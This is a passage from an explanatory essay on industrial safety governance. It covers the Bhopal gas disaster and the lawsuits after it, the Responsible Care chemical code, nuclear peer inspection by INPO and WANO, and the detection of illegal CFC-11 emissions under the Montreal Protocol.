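Officials first counted 2,259 deaths, and the government of Madhya Pradesh, the state that includes Bhopal, later confirmed 3,787. Independent estimates are much higher. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. In 2006 the Indian government reported 558,125 injuries, including 38,478 temporary partial injuries and about 3,900 severely and permanently disabling ones.

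The higher totals include people who died years later, often of damaged lungs. To attribute such a death to the gas, a doctor needs to know how much of it the person breathed, and nobody measured this at the time. When the plant restarted to use up its remaining MIC, many survivors fled and never came back, so researchers could not follow their health. In the first days, people buried and cremated many bodies before anyone recorded the names. Families had to prove their claims with documents that the poorest often lacked. The official figure is therefore almost certainly too low, but the larger estimates depend on assumptions about the later deaths that are now hard to check.

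### The sabotage claim

Union Carbide maintains that a disgruntled worker deliberately connected a water hose to the tank. Consultants the company hired made this case in 1988, reporting that a pressure gauge was missing from the tank the next morning, that a supervisor had found a hose running nearby, and that workers had altered the plant's records.

Indian government scientists and many former workers blamed an accident. On the evening of the leak, a worker had been flushing pipes without inserting a metal disc to seal them off from the rest of the system. Water could have passed through connecting pipes and leaky valves into the tank. The consultants objected that the water would have had to get past several closed valves, and that investigators who later drilled into the lowest pipe on the route found it dry.

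That objection has some weight, but the company's sabotage theory is not well established. Prosecutors have never charged anyone with sabotage, and Union Carbide settled the lawsuit, so it never had to prove the claim at trial. Much of the theory rests on interviews that the company's consultants conducted long after the event with workers who had reasons to protect themselves.

Even if Union Carbide is right that an angry employee put water in the MIC tank, its managers are still largely to blame. Water in the tank was a foreseeable danger, however it got there, and the safeguards were meant to deal with it. If one employee with a hose could kill thousands of people, the company had even more reason to keep the refrigeration running.

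### Why the threat of a lawsuit did not make the plant safe

In principle, a company that must pay for the harm it causes will spend money to avoid causing it. India's government took over the victims' claims and sued Union Carbide in the United States, where courts award much larger sums than Indian courts do. The company argued that the case belonged in India, and in 1986 a judge in New York agreed. India then claimed $3.3 billion. In February 1989 its Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, about a seventh of that, and Union Carbide's share price rose on the news. Even if the families of the dead had received nothing, the settlement would have come to about $840 for each recorded injury.

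The criminal case moved even more slowly. Police arrested Warren Anderson, the parent company's chairman, when he flew to Bhopal four days after the leak. He got bail, left the country, and died in 2014 without returning to face trial. In June 2010 an Indian court found seven of the subsidiary's former managers guilty of causing death by negligence. It sentenced them to two years in prison and fined them about $2,000 each, then released them on bail the same day.

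The economist Steven Shavell had worked out why liability can fail in this way. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he compared lawsuits after an accident with rules set beforehand. He identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), he studied injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do.

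A simple version of the argument uses four quantities. Let x be what a firm spends on safety, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the firm chooses x to make

x + p(x)H

as small as possible. But a firm with assets A, and a chance q of having to pay if an accident happens, will minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(H, A).

If the firm has less than H, or might escape paying, the second formula gives the accident less weight than the first, so the firm stops adding safeguards too early. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by one in a thousand. If the disaster would do $3.3 billion of harm, the safeguard prevents $3.3 million of expected harm a year and is well worth buying. But a firm that expects to pay only $470 million would save $470,000 a year in expected payments, so it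 would do better financially without the safeguard.

Union Carbide does not fit the model perfectly. It was one of the largest chemical companies in the world and could have paid far more than $470 million, although its Indian subsidiary could not. The chance of escaping a large judgment probably matters more here than a lack of assets, because the parent company was overseas and legally separate from the subsidiary, which made its wealth harder for the victims to reach. The disaster also hurt the company in other ways, as its shares fell sharply in the weeks afterwards and it sold some of its best-known businesses while fighting off a takeover.

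Nothing suggests that the managers at Bhopal made this calculation. They may not have believed that the tank could cause a disaster, and a larger penalty does little to influence someone who sees no chance of incurring it. This strengthens the case for rules set in advance. An inspector can see that a refrigeration unit is off and order the plant to restart it before anyone is hurt, whatever the manager believes about the risk.

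But rules work only if somebody enforces them. Madhya Pradesh had 15 factory inspectors for more than 8,000 factories, and they understood far less about MIC than Union Carbide did. Shavell thought that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment generally call for direct regulation. But in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he considered a regulator who knows too little about the risk, and found that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

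### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

Bhopal damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Most people did not distinguish one company from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members.

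The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered pollution, chemical process safety, employee health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and relations with neighbours. Together the codes listed more than 100 management practices. They required companies to carry out certain activities but not to achieve specific results. For instance, a firm had to work on reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and could in theory comply by using less office paper.

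Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. No outside auditor had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of the study it had never expelled one. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited how far rival firms could punish each other.

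A code like this can attract poor performers, a problem that economists call adverse selection. Suppose that neighbours, customers and regulators can't easily tell a clean plant from a dirty one, and treat membership as a sign of care. A clean firm gains little from joining because it has few accidents or spills to explain, but a dirty firm can say after a spill that it was following the industry's accepted practice. The dirtiest firms therefore have the strongest reason to join, unless the code requires costly improvements and somebody checks that they are made. The improvements would then cost a dirty firm more than membership is worth to it.

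Firms that have joined the code may also relax their efforts because outsiders have stopped pressing them to improve, an example of moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each firm therefore has a reason to let the others make the improvements.

Supporters of the programme reasonably replied that chief executives who had to discuss their progress in front of their peers might feel ashamed of lagging behind, and that engineers who met at workshops could learn cheaper ways to cut waste. New habits might also form without enforcement. If so, members should have improved faster than other firms.

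### Pollution and accidents among the members

King and Lenox tested this with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of emissions that American factories must report. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

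In 1990, the programme's members were dirtier than comparable non-members and tended to work in dirtier sectors of the industry. They then improved more slowly relative to their sectors, with a firm-level gap of 0.045 standard deviations a year, measured among similar plants. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but most of the speed-up in reductions came from non-members. Their yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than two.

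These results are better evidence of weak incentives than of dirty firms being drawn to the code. The association required all its existing members to adopt Responsible Care, so many never separately chose to join it. Firms that joined after 1990 were somewhat dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were the firms that left, and King and Lenox found no sign that the membership was getting worse.

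The finding that members improved more slowly is also less certain than the finding that they didn't do better. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied on firms that joined or left, and few did after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

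Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the possibility that firms joined the code because of problems that also affected their pollution. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, if local pressure makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code becomes cheaper for Dow, but that pressure does not directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant. The researchers could then compare plants whose owners were more or less likely to join for reasons unconnected with those plants.

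They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase cancelled roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and several of its calculations for air pollution showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent. The method also assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which is doubtful when engineers at the same company talk to each other. But neither version found that the code made the average member pollute less.

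The same two researchers reached a much more favourable result on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 per cent if the usual accident rate is the same in both calculations. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

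A firm's own interests may explain why the code seems to have worked better for accidents than for pollution. An explosion destroys the firm's equipment, injures its workers and stops production, so managers have good reason to follow advice on preventing one. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and the firm saves money by not reducing them. Advice is enough when a company already wants the result, but the company needs some outside pressure when only its neighbours benefit.

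For disasters like Bhopal, the accident study matters more than the pollution studies. The harm from pollution depends mainly on the industry's total, which fell by nearly half even though some companies lagged, but a single plant can cause a catastrophic leak however safe the others are. The accident study suggests that a voluntary code can reduce ordinary accidents, but disasters on the scale of Bhopal are far too rare to measure whether the code prevents them. The code also did nothing about plants whose owners never joined.

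### Outside auditors

The association eventually added outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports its spokesman as saying that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes how every participant had to obtain independent certification from 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal government report that his research with Lenox contributed directly to improving the programme. He argues that effective codes need both pressure from governments or campaigners and impartial checks on whether members comply.

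The effect of certification is hard to isolate because the requirement applied to all members at once, and members differ from other firms in size and business. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe researchers as sharply divided over whether voluntary pollution programmes work.

Certification is also weaker when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, because an auditor who reports bad news may lose the customer. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Nuclear power companies in the United States built a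 stronger form of self-regulation than the chemical industry's, backed by a government regulator that could shut plants down.

### American law after Bhopal and its status in 2026

Many Americans at first saw Bhopal as a problem of poor countries. Then, in August 1985, a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The law requires companies to tell local officials what hazardous chemicals they store, and it requires communities to plan for a leak. It also created the Toxics Release Inventory. Companies report their own releases to the inventory, but without those figures nobody could have shown that Responsible Care's members were lagging behind.

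Disclosure gives neighbours and journalists some power over a plant, but it does not require the plant to repair its safety equipment. Congress therefore ordered two sets of safety rules in 1990. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the first in 1992. It requires employers that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, maintain their equipment and train their workers. The second, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program, protects people outside the plant. The program covers about 12,000 facilities, according to *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (Minovi, 2026).

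The disclosure law is still in force. In June 2026 the EPA updated its chemical hazard categories to match those used in workplaces, a technical change that companies must adopt by January 2028 (National Law Review, *EPA Conforms EPCRA Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

The Risk Management Program has been much less stable. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The Texas Lawbook's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026) reports that every administration since has rewritten the programme, with Democrats tightening it and Republicans loosening it. The current version dates from 2024, but many of its main requirements don't take effect until 2027.

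In February 2026 the EPA proposed to cut back the 2024 version before those duties took full effect. The proposal covers third-party audits, workers' participation and public access to information, among other things. The EPA argues in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that some rules duplicate OSHA's and that no specific data show they reduce accidents. The Office of Management and Budget lists the measure as still a proposal and gives an estimate that it would save industry about $235 million to $242 million a year. That averages roughly $20,000 a year for each of 12,000 facilities.

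It is fair to ask for evidence that a costly rule works, and the studies of Responsible Care show why good intentions are not enough. But duties cannot produce data before they take effect, and disasters are so rare that a useful rule might go decades without measurable proof. Frequently rewriting rules also does harm, since a company has little reason to invest in meeting a rule that the next administration may repeal.

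Critics of the proposal point to a recent rise in accidents. The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks* reports that companies notified the federal chemical safety board of 131 accidents last year, up from 83 in 2021, and that accidents with deaths or injuries rose from 60 to 89. Mandatory reporting began only in 2020, so some of the increase may come from better reporting. The figures also can't show what the 2024 rules would achieve once fully in force.

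One requirement the EPA wants to remove would make some existing plants examine safer technologies, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). Such a study might lead a plant to store less of a poison or stop using it. The plant in Institute kept large amounts of MIC for more than 25 years after Bhopal. In August 2008 an explosion there killed two workers and threw debris towards an MIC tank, which a steel shield protected. Bayer, by then the owner, gave up MIC at the site in 2011, so neither a careless manager nor a saboteur can release it there any more.

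## Nuclear power companies that police one another after Three Mile Island

After an accident that killed nobody, American nuclear power companies adopted much more intrusive self-regulation than the chemical industry did. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because the radioactive waste in its fuel keeps decaying, so water must keep flowing over the fuel. On 28 March 1979, a pump fault shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because an indicator light showed that it had received the signal to close. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half the fuel melted, though very little radiation reached the surrounding area.

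Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the pumps. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged colleagues to warn customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

### Why every company feared the worst operator

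*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews and concludes that safety practice before 1979 had been appalling. Officials told Rees that each company had behaved like an independent barony. After Three Mile Island, executives realised that the public would not distinguish between a good operator and a bad one. Another meltdown anywhere in the country might have led the government to close every plant, and the companies had invested billions of dollars in them.

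The chemical industry's reputation suffered in the same way after Bhopal, but nobody was likely to shut down every chemical plant in America. Nuclear companies could lose everything through another company's carelessness, so they had a reason to spend money on a rival's safety. They could also send help to the weakest companies, much as governments paid for smallpox vaccination abroad.

Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident had just recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, alongside strict rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

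### Inspections, grades and insurance

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official American report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked at the time. Twenty-six companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for up to two years. The rest worked for other power companies and joined for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site watching people work and testing operators in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to do only what a list required.

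INPO also matched the industry's salaries. Government agencies often can't, so their inspectors may know less than the companies they inspect, as happened at Bhopal.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets the chief executives in a private room and reveals every grade. In 2010 about 40 per cent of sites got a 1 and most of the others a 2. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade there to the heads of all the other companies, who might then offer to lend him staff. At the dinner afterwards INPO announced only the top grades. One executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he found INPO far more serious than any other organisation he was involved with.

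The grades also affect the cost of insurance. American law limits what a nuclear company must pay its neighbours after an accident, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak reason to take care. But the companies insure their own plants against damage and lost production through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It charges less for sites with good grades, and it would consider ending cover for a company that left INPO, though none had ever left. The insurer is protecting the companies' own property, but precautions that prevent a meltdown also protect the neighbours.

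INPO also shares lessons from incidents on a private website, without naming the plant. If Three Mile Island's operators had received such a report about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, they might have kept the pumps running.

The public never sees the grades. INPO discusses trends with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. Edward Blandford and Michael May, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (2012), consider this a good balance between openness and privacy. People are more willing to admit mistakes to colleagues who will keep them private. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether inspectors who depend on the industry's money can be impartial, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether they are.

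### Operators asleep at Peach Bottom

In the 1980s INPO spent more than two years trying to change Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described these efforts in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that Peach Bottom was getting worse and told the chief executive in person. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, and Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". The managers were defensive. In April 1986 Pate travelled to Philadelphia to raise a recent error in handling the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. Similar errors had occurred at other plants, but nobody had trained Peach Bottom's operators to avoid them. In November, after another inspection, INPO raised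 the plant's grade to 4.

The regulator was not having much success either. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, which it blamed partly on complacency. In November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately to express his concern.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and improve their conduct. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, and when that failed, they went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency received a report on 24 March 1987 that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the company to shut down the one reactor still running. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that at least twice, three of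 the four people responsible for running the plant had been asleep at once.

The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. But Pate credited the engineers in his letter, and Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, likewise traces the order to information the NRC received that March. INPO may not have known about the sleeping. The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, so it had begun by about the time INPO raised the grade.

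The company then tried to restart the plant with a recovery plan that blamed the operators and changed little at headquarters. In August 1987 Pate warned a board committee that the plan might satisfy the NRC but any improvement was unlikely to last. The NRC's commissioners rejected the company's explanation the following month, and INPO put the plant back in its lowest category. In his January letter Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He added that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

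Austin forwarded it on 29 January, adding that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. In March the company brought back a former executive as president and announced that its chief executive would retire, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). About half the new managers came from outside the company, which now promoted people for performance, not seniority, according to a memo on a commissioner's visit in March 1989, filed with Stello's paper. The NRC allowed a restart in April 1989.

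The NRC's shutdown order stopped operators from sleeping on the job, which INPO's warnings and the NRC's earlier fine had failed to do. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a new $1.25 million fine. The total was more than a thousand times the 1986 fine. The NRC also fined 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each, its first penalties against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

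INPO probably had more influence on who ran the company afterwards. It had pressed for changes in senior management, and the resignation came soon after its letter. But by then the company had been paying for a closed plant for ten months and needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. Insurance had made little difference, although the company had arranged in 1984 for its insurer to receive every INPO report.

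### Safer reactors, and who deserves the credit

American reactors became more reliable after 1980. The oil spill commission found that automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer and collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. The average reactor produced about 56 per cent of the electricity it could have produced running at full power all year in 1980, and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Fewer breakdowns meant more revenue, so companies had their own reasons to follow INPO's advice, as chemical companies did with advice on preventing explosions.

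No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this is only limited evidence that reactors became safer after the accident. By 1979 the country's reactors had run for a combined 500 years or so, with one large meltdown. If the risk had stayed at one in 500 for each year of operation, the chance of no meltdown in the next 4,000 reactor-years would have been only about one in 3,000. The risk since 1979 has therefore almost certainly been lower than one in 500, but it may have been lower before then too. If it had been one in 5,000 all along, there would have been a 10 per cent chance of at least one meltdown by 1979 and a 45 per cent chance of none in the following 4,000 reactor-years.

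INPO's share of the improvement is harder to estimate. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies outside it, but every American nuclear company joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC was also changing at the time. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a history paper held by Virginia Tech, credits the NRC's reforms between 1979 and 1985 with helping to make the industry relatively safe. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear (Information) Power*, describes how the NRC and the industry each built a system for sharing incident reports, so an operator who avoided a mistake might have learned of it from either system.

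The reactors and their owners also changed. New plants tend to have more faults, and most American reactors were past that stage by the 1990s. Some of the worst performers closed, which improved the average without making any remaining plant safer. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few large companies bought reactors from smaller ones. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that these last two changes raised reactors' output by about 10 per cent, mainly because the reactors shut down less often and for less time.

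INPO probably deserves some of the credit, because it gave companies information and criticism they would not otherwise have had. The available evidence can't show how much of the credit it deserves.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers repairing cracks at Davis-Besse found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten away about 15 centimetres of steel over several years. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the water, which was at more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water much faster than Three Mile Island did.

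The industry had known since the 1980s that leaking boric acid corrodes this kind of steel. In 2000, workers at Davis-Besse photographed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid, but the company did not clean and inspect the lid properly. INPO's visiting experts did not find the damage either.

The regulator failed as well. In 2001 the NRC had asked plants of this type to check for cracks by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, but the company argued for more time, and the agency let the plant run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that wanting to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the agency's decision. The plant stayed closed for two years, and in 2006 its owner agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC.

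At Peach Bottom, the NRC acted firmly when pressure from the industry failed. At Davis-Besse, both the industry and the regulator accepted the company's assurances, so both layers of inspection failed together, as the safeguards at Bhopal had.

### An association for the whole world

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Here too, there had been an earlier warning. Tests at another Soviet plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of this type of reactor, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous that was. In May 1989 the world's nuclear companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). According to *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012), they did so because they had realised that an event at one plant would affect every plant.

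WANO copied INPO's inspections and incident reports but had much less power over its members. It had no grades like INPO's and proposed introducing them only after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Its members answered to dozens of regulators, some strict and some timid. Blandford and May thought that differences in law and national priorities would make INPO's system hard to extend abroad.

Felgate (2011), then WANO's managing director, was unusually frank about its results in *Post-Fukushima WANO*. WANO aimed to inspect every nuclear station at least once every six years, but 21 stations were overdue, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between inspections. About 30 reactors reported no incidents. Sixty-two per cent of the most important events in 2010 were directly related to problems that operators could already have learned about. Average performance had improved over 20 years, but the gap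 between the best and worst quarters of the industry had not closed.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off the power for its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a wave there could reach more than 15 metres, well over twice the height the plant could withstand. In 2012 TEPCO admitted that it had known its defences were insufficient and had feared that improving them might force it to shut the plant, according to Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012).

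A flood damaged safety equipment at Blayais, a French nuclear plant, in 1999, and European companies strengthened their defences as a result. Japanese companies knew about this, and the Carnegie Endowment (2012) concluded that TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, could and should have done the same. It also faulted the Japanese regulator for not reviewing TEPCO's tsunami simulations.

In 2000 a former General Electric inspector told Japan's nuclear regulator that TEPCO had hidden cracks in its reactors. The regulator gave his name to the company, and the public didn't learn of the falsified records for two years. A similar tip at Peach Bottom had closed the plant within a week. Fear of a shutdown can make a company improve its plant if it expects someone to find the faults, but otherwise it gives the company a reason to keep quiet about them.

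WANO maintained that Fukushima "was not a failure of WANO", but admitted gaps in its work on emergencies and plant design, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. The defence is partly fair, because WANO was set up to improve how people ran their plants, and a sea wall is part of a plant's design. But its chairman, Laurent Stricker, said in April 2011 that the industry had been overconfident, as Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) reported. WANO also compared plants all over the world, so it was well placed to ask why European companies had raised their flood defences and TEPCO had not.

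In October 2011, WANO's members agreed to more frequent inspections that would also cover emergency plans and company headquarters. Dalrymple, writing in a trade magazine, reported that by 2013 the target was one inspection every four years, the staff was on course to more than double, and every reactor was reporting incidents. The inspection reports remain confidential. These changes address several of the weaknesses Felgate described, but they are better evidence of WANO's activity than of the plants' safety. WANO still can't close a reactor or make a national regulator do so.

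### When companies can police one another

INPO's success depended on conditions that most industries lack. The table compares them with those of Responsible Care in the 1990s.

| Condition | American nuclear power | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every company that ran a reactor, 26 in 2010 | About 130 firms, with most firms outside |
| Shared reputation | One accident could close every plant | Bhopal hurt the industry's image but did not threaten to close it |
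| Inspection | INPO staff and employees of other companies | Each firm graded itself |
| Cost of doing badly | Criticism from other chief executives, dearer insurance | Expulsion in theory, never used |
| Regulator | Licensed every reactor and could close it | No general federal safety licence to withdraw |

Having few companies helped, because 26 chief executives can fit in one room and know one another. Power companies in the 1980s were also mostly local monopolies, so a company lost little by teaching another how to run its plant, whereas chemical companies compete for customers and guard their methods. The reactors were similar enough that an engineer from one plant could judge another plant.

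Peer control probably depends on a government regulator more than on any other condition. Peach Bottom's managers ignored their peers until the NRC closed the plant. The oil spill commission gives two examples of what can happen when the government steps back. In 2004 American financial regulators let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. The regulators ended it as a failure in 2008, during the financial crisis. Electricity companies persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

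Even under good conditions, peer control remedies carelessness and complacency but would do little to stop an employee who wanted to cause a meltdown. Nuclear plants rely on guards and background checks for that.

The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended that oil companies create their own version of INPO. The companies could afford it, had a shared reputation to protect, and needed the government's permission to drill. But there were many more of them than nuclear companies, their equipment varied more, and, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out, they had more to fear from competition law and from revealing trade secrets. The commission insisted that the new body stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, which had long opposed stricter safety rules, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for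 Offshore Safety inside that institute.

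## Illegal CFC-11 production under the ozone treaty

No single factory can ruin the ozone layer, whereas one careless reactor operator could have ruined the whole American nuclear industry. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China secretly made and used CFC-11, a gas that every country had agreed to give up. They released thousands of tonnes a year, and the ozone layer's recovery slowed but did not stop.

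CFC-11 is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that boils just above room temperature, so manufacturers mixed it into liquid plastic to form the bubbles in insulating foam for refrigerators and buildings. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and stay in the air for decades. When they drift into the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone repeatedly (FinanzNachrichten, *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area*, 2026). The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer was thinning sharply over Antarctica every spring.

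### How the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987 and later tightened, required industrial countries to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exemptions. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join lost suppliers and customers. Richer members paid into a Multilateral Fund, set up in 1990, which helped factories in poorer countries switch to other chemicals. Every country eventually joined. The treaty has ended the use of 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

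The treaty has no inspectors like those who enforce the ban on chemical weapons. Governments report their own production, and their figures for CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. Those figures leave out any production a government doesn't know about, and may leave out production it tolerates, since it has little reason to report it.

### A decline that slowed down

Scientists can check these reports by measuring the air. CFC-11 has no natural source, and it mixes throughout the atmosphere. Sunlight destroys it slowly, and the average molecule lasts about 57.5 years. Researchers can therefore calculate emissions from a simple balance:

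emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air.

From 2002 to 2012 the atmosphere held on average about 6 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas has an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 104,000 tonnes (6 million divided by 57.5) were destroyed each year. The total fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, or about 51,000 tonnes, so emissions must have added about 53,000 tonnes a year.

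Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used a fuller version of this calculation in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* and estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year. Some emissions were expected because old foam leaks, and in 2008 existing products, mostly foam, still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11. As that store emptied, the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year. Instead, between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell only about half as fast as in the decade to 2012. The researchers estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, to 67,000 in 2014–2016.

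The calculation could have been wrong. If winds had carried less CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it, the decline would also have slowed, and the slowdown would have appeared in the calculation as new emissions. Winds vary from year to year, and there was a strong El Niño in 2015–16.

The team therefore compared the two hemispheres. Most industry is in the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so new emissions raise the northern concentration more than the southern one at first. The difference between them grew by 50 per cent after 2012. It did not grow when the researchers ran detailed atmospheric models with real weather but constant emissions.

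Measurements from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. Winds bring air from Asia to the observatory in autumn. After 2012, but not before, CFC-11 levels there rose and fell together with those of two industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

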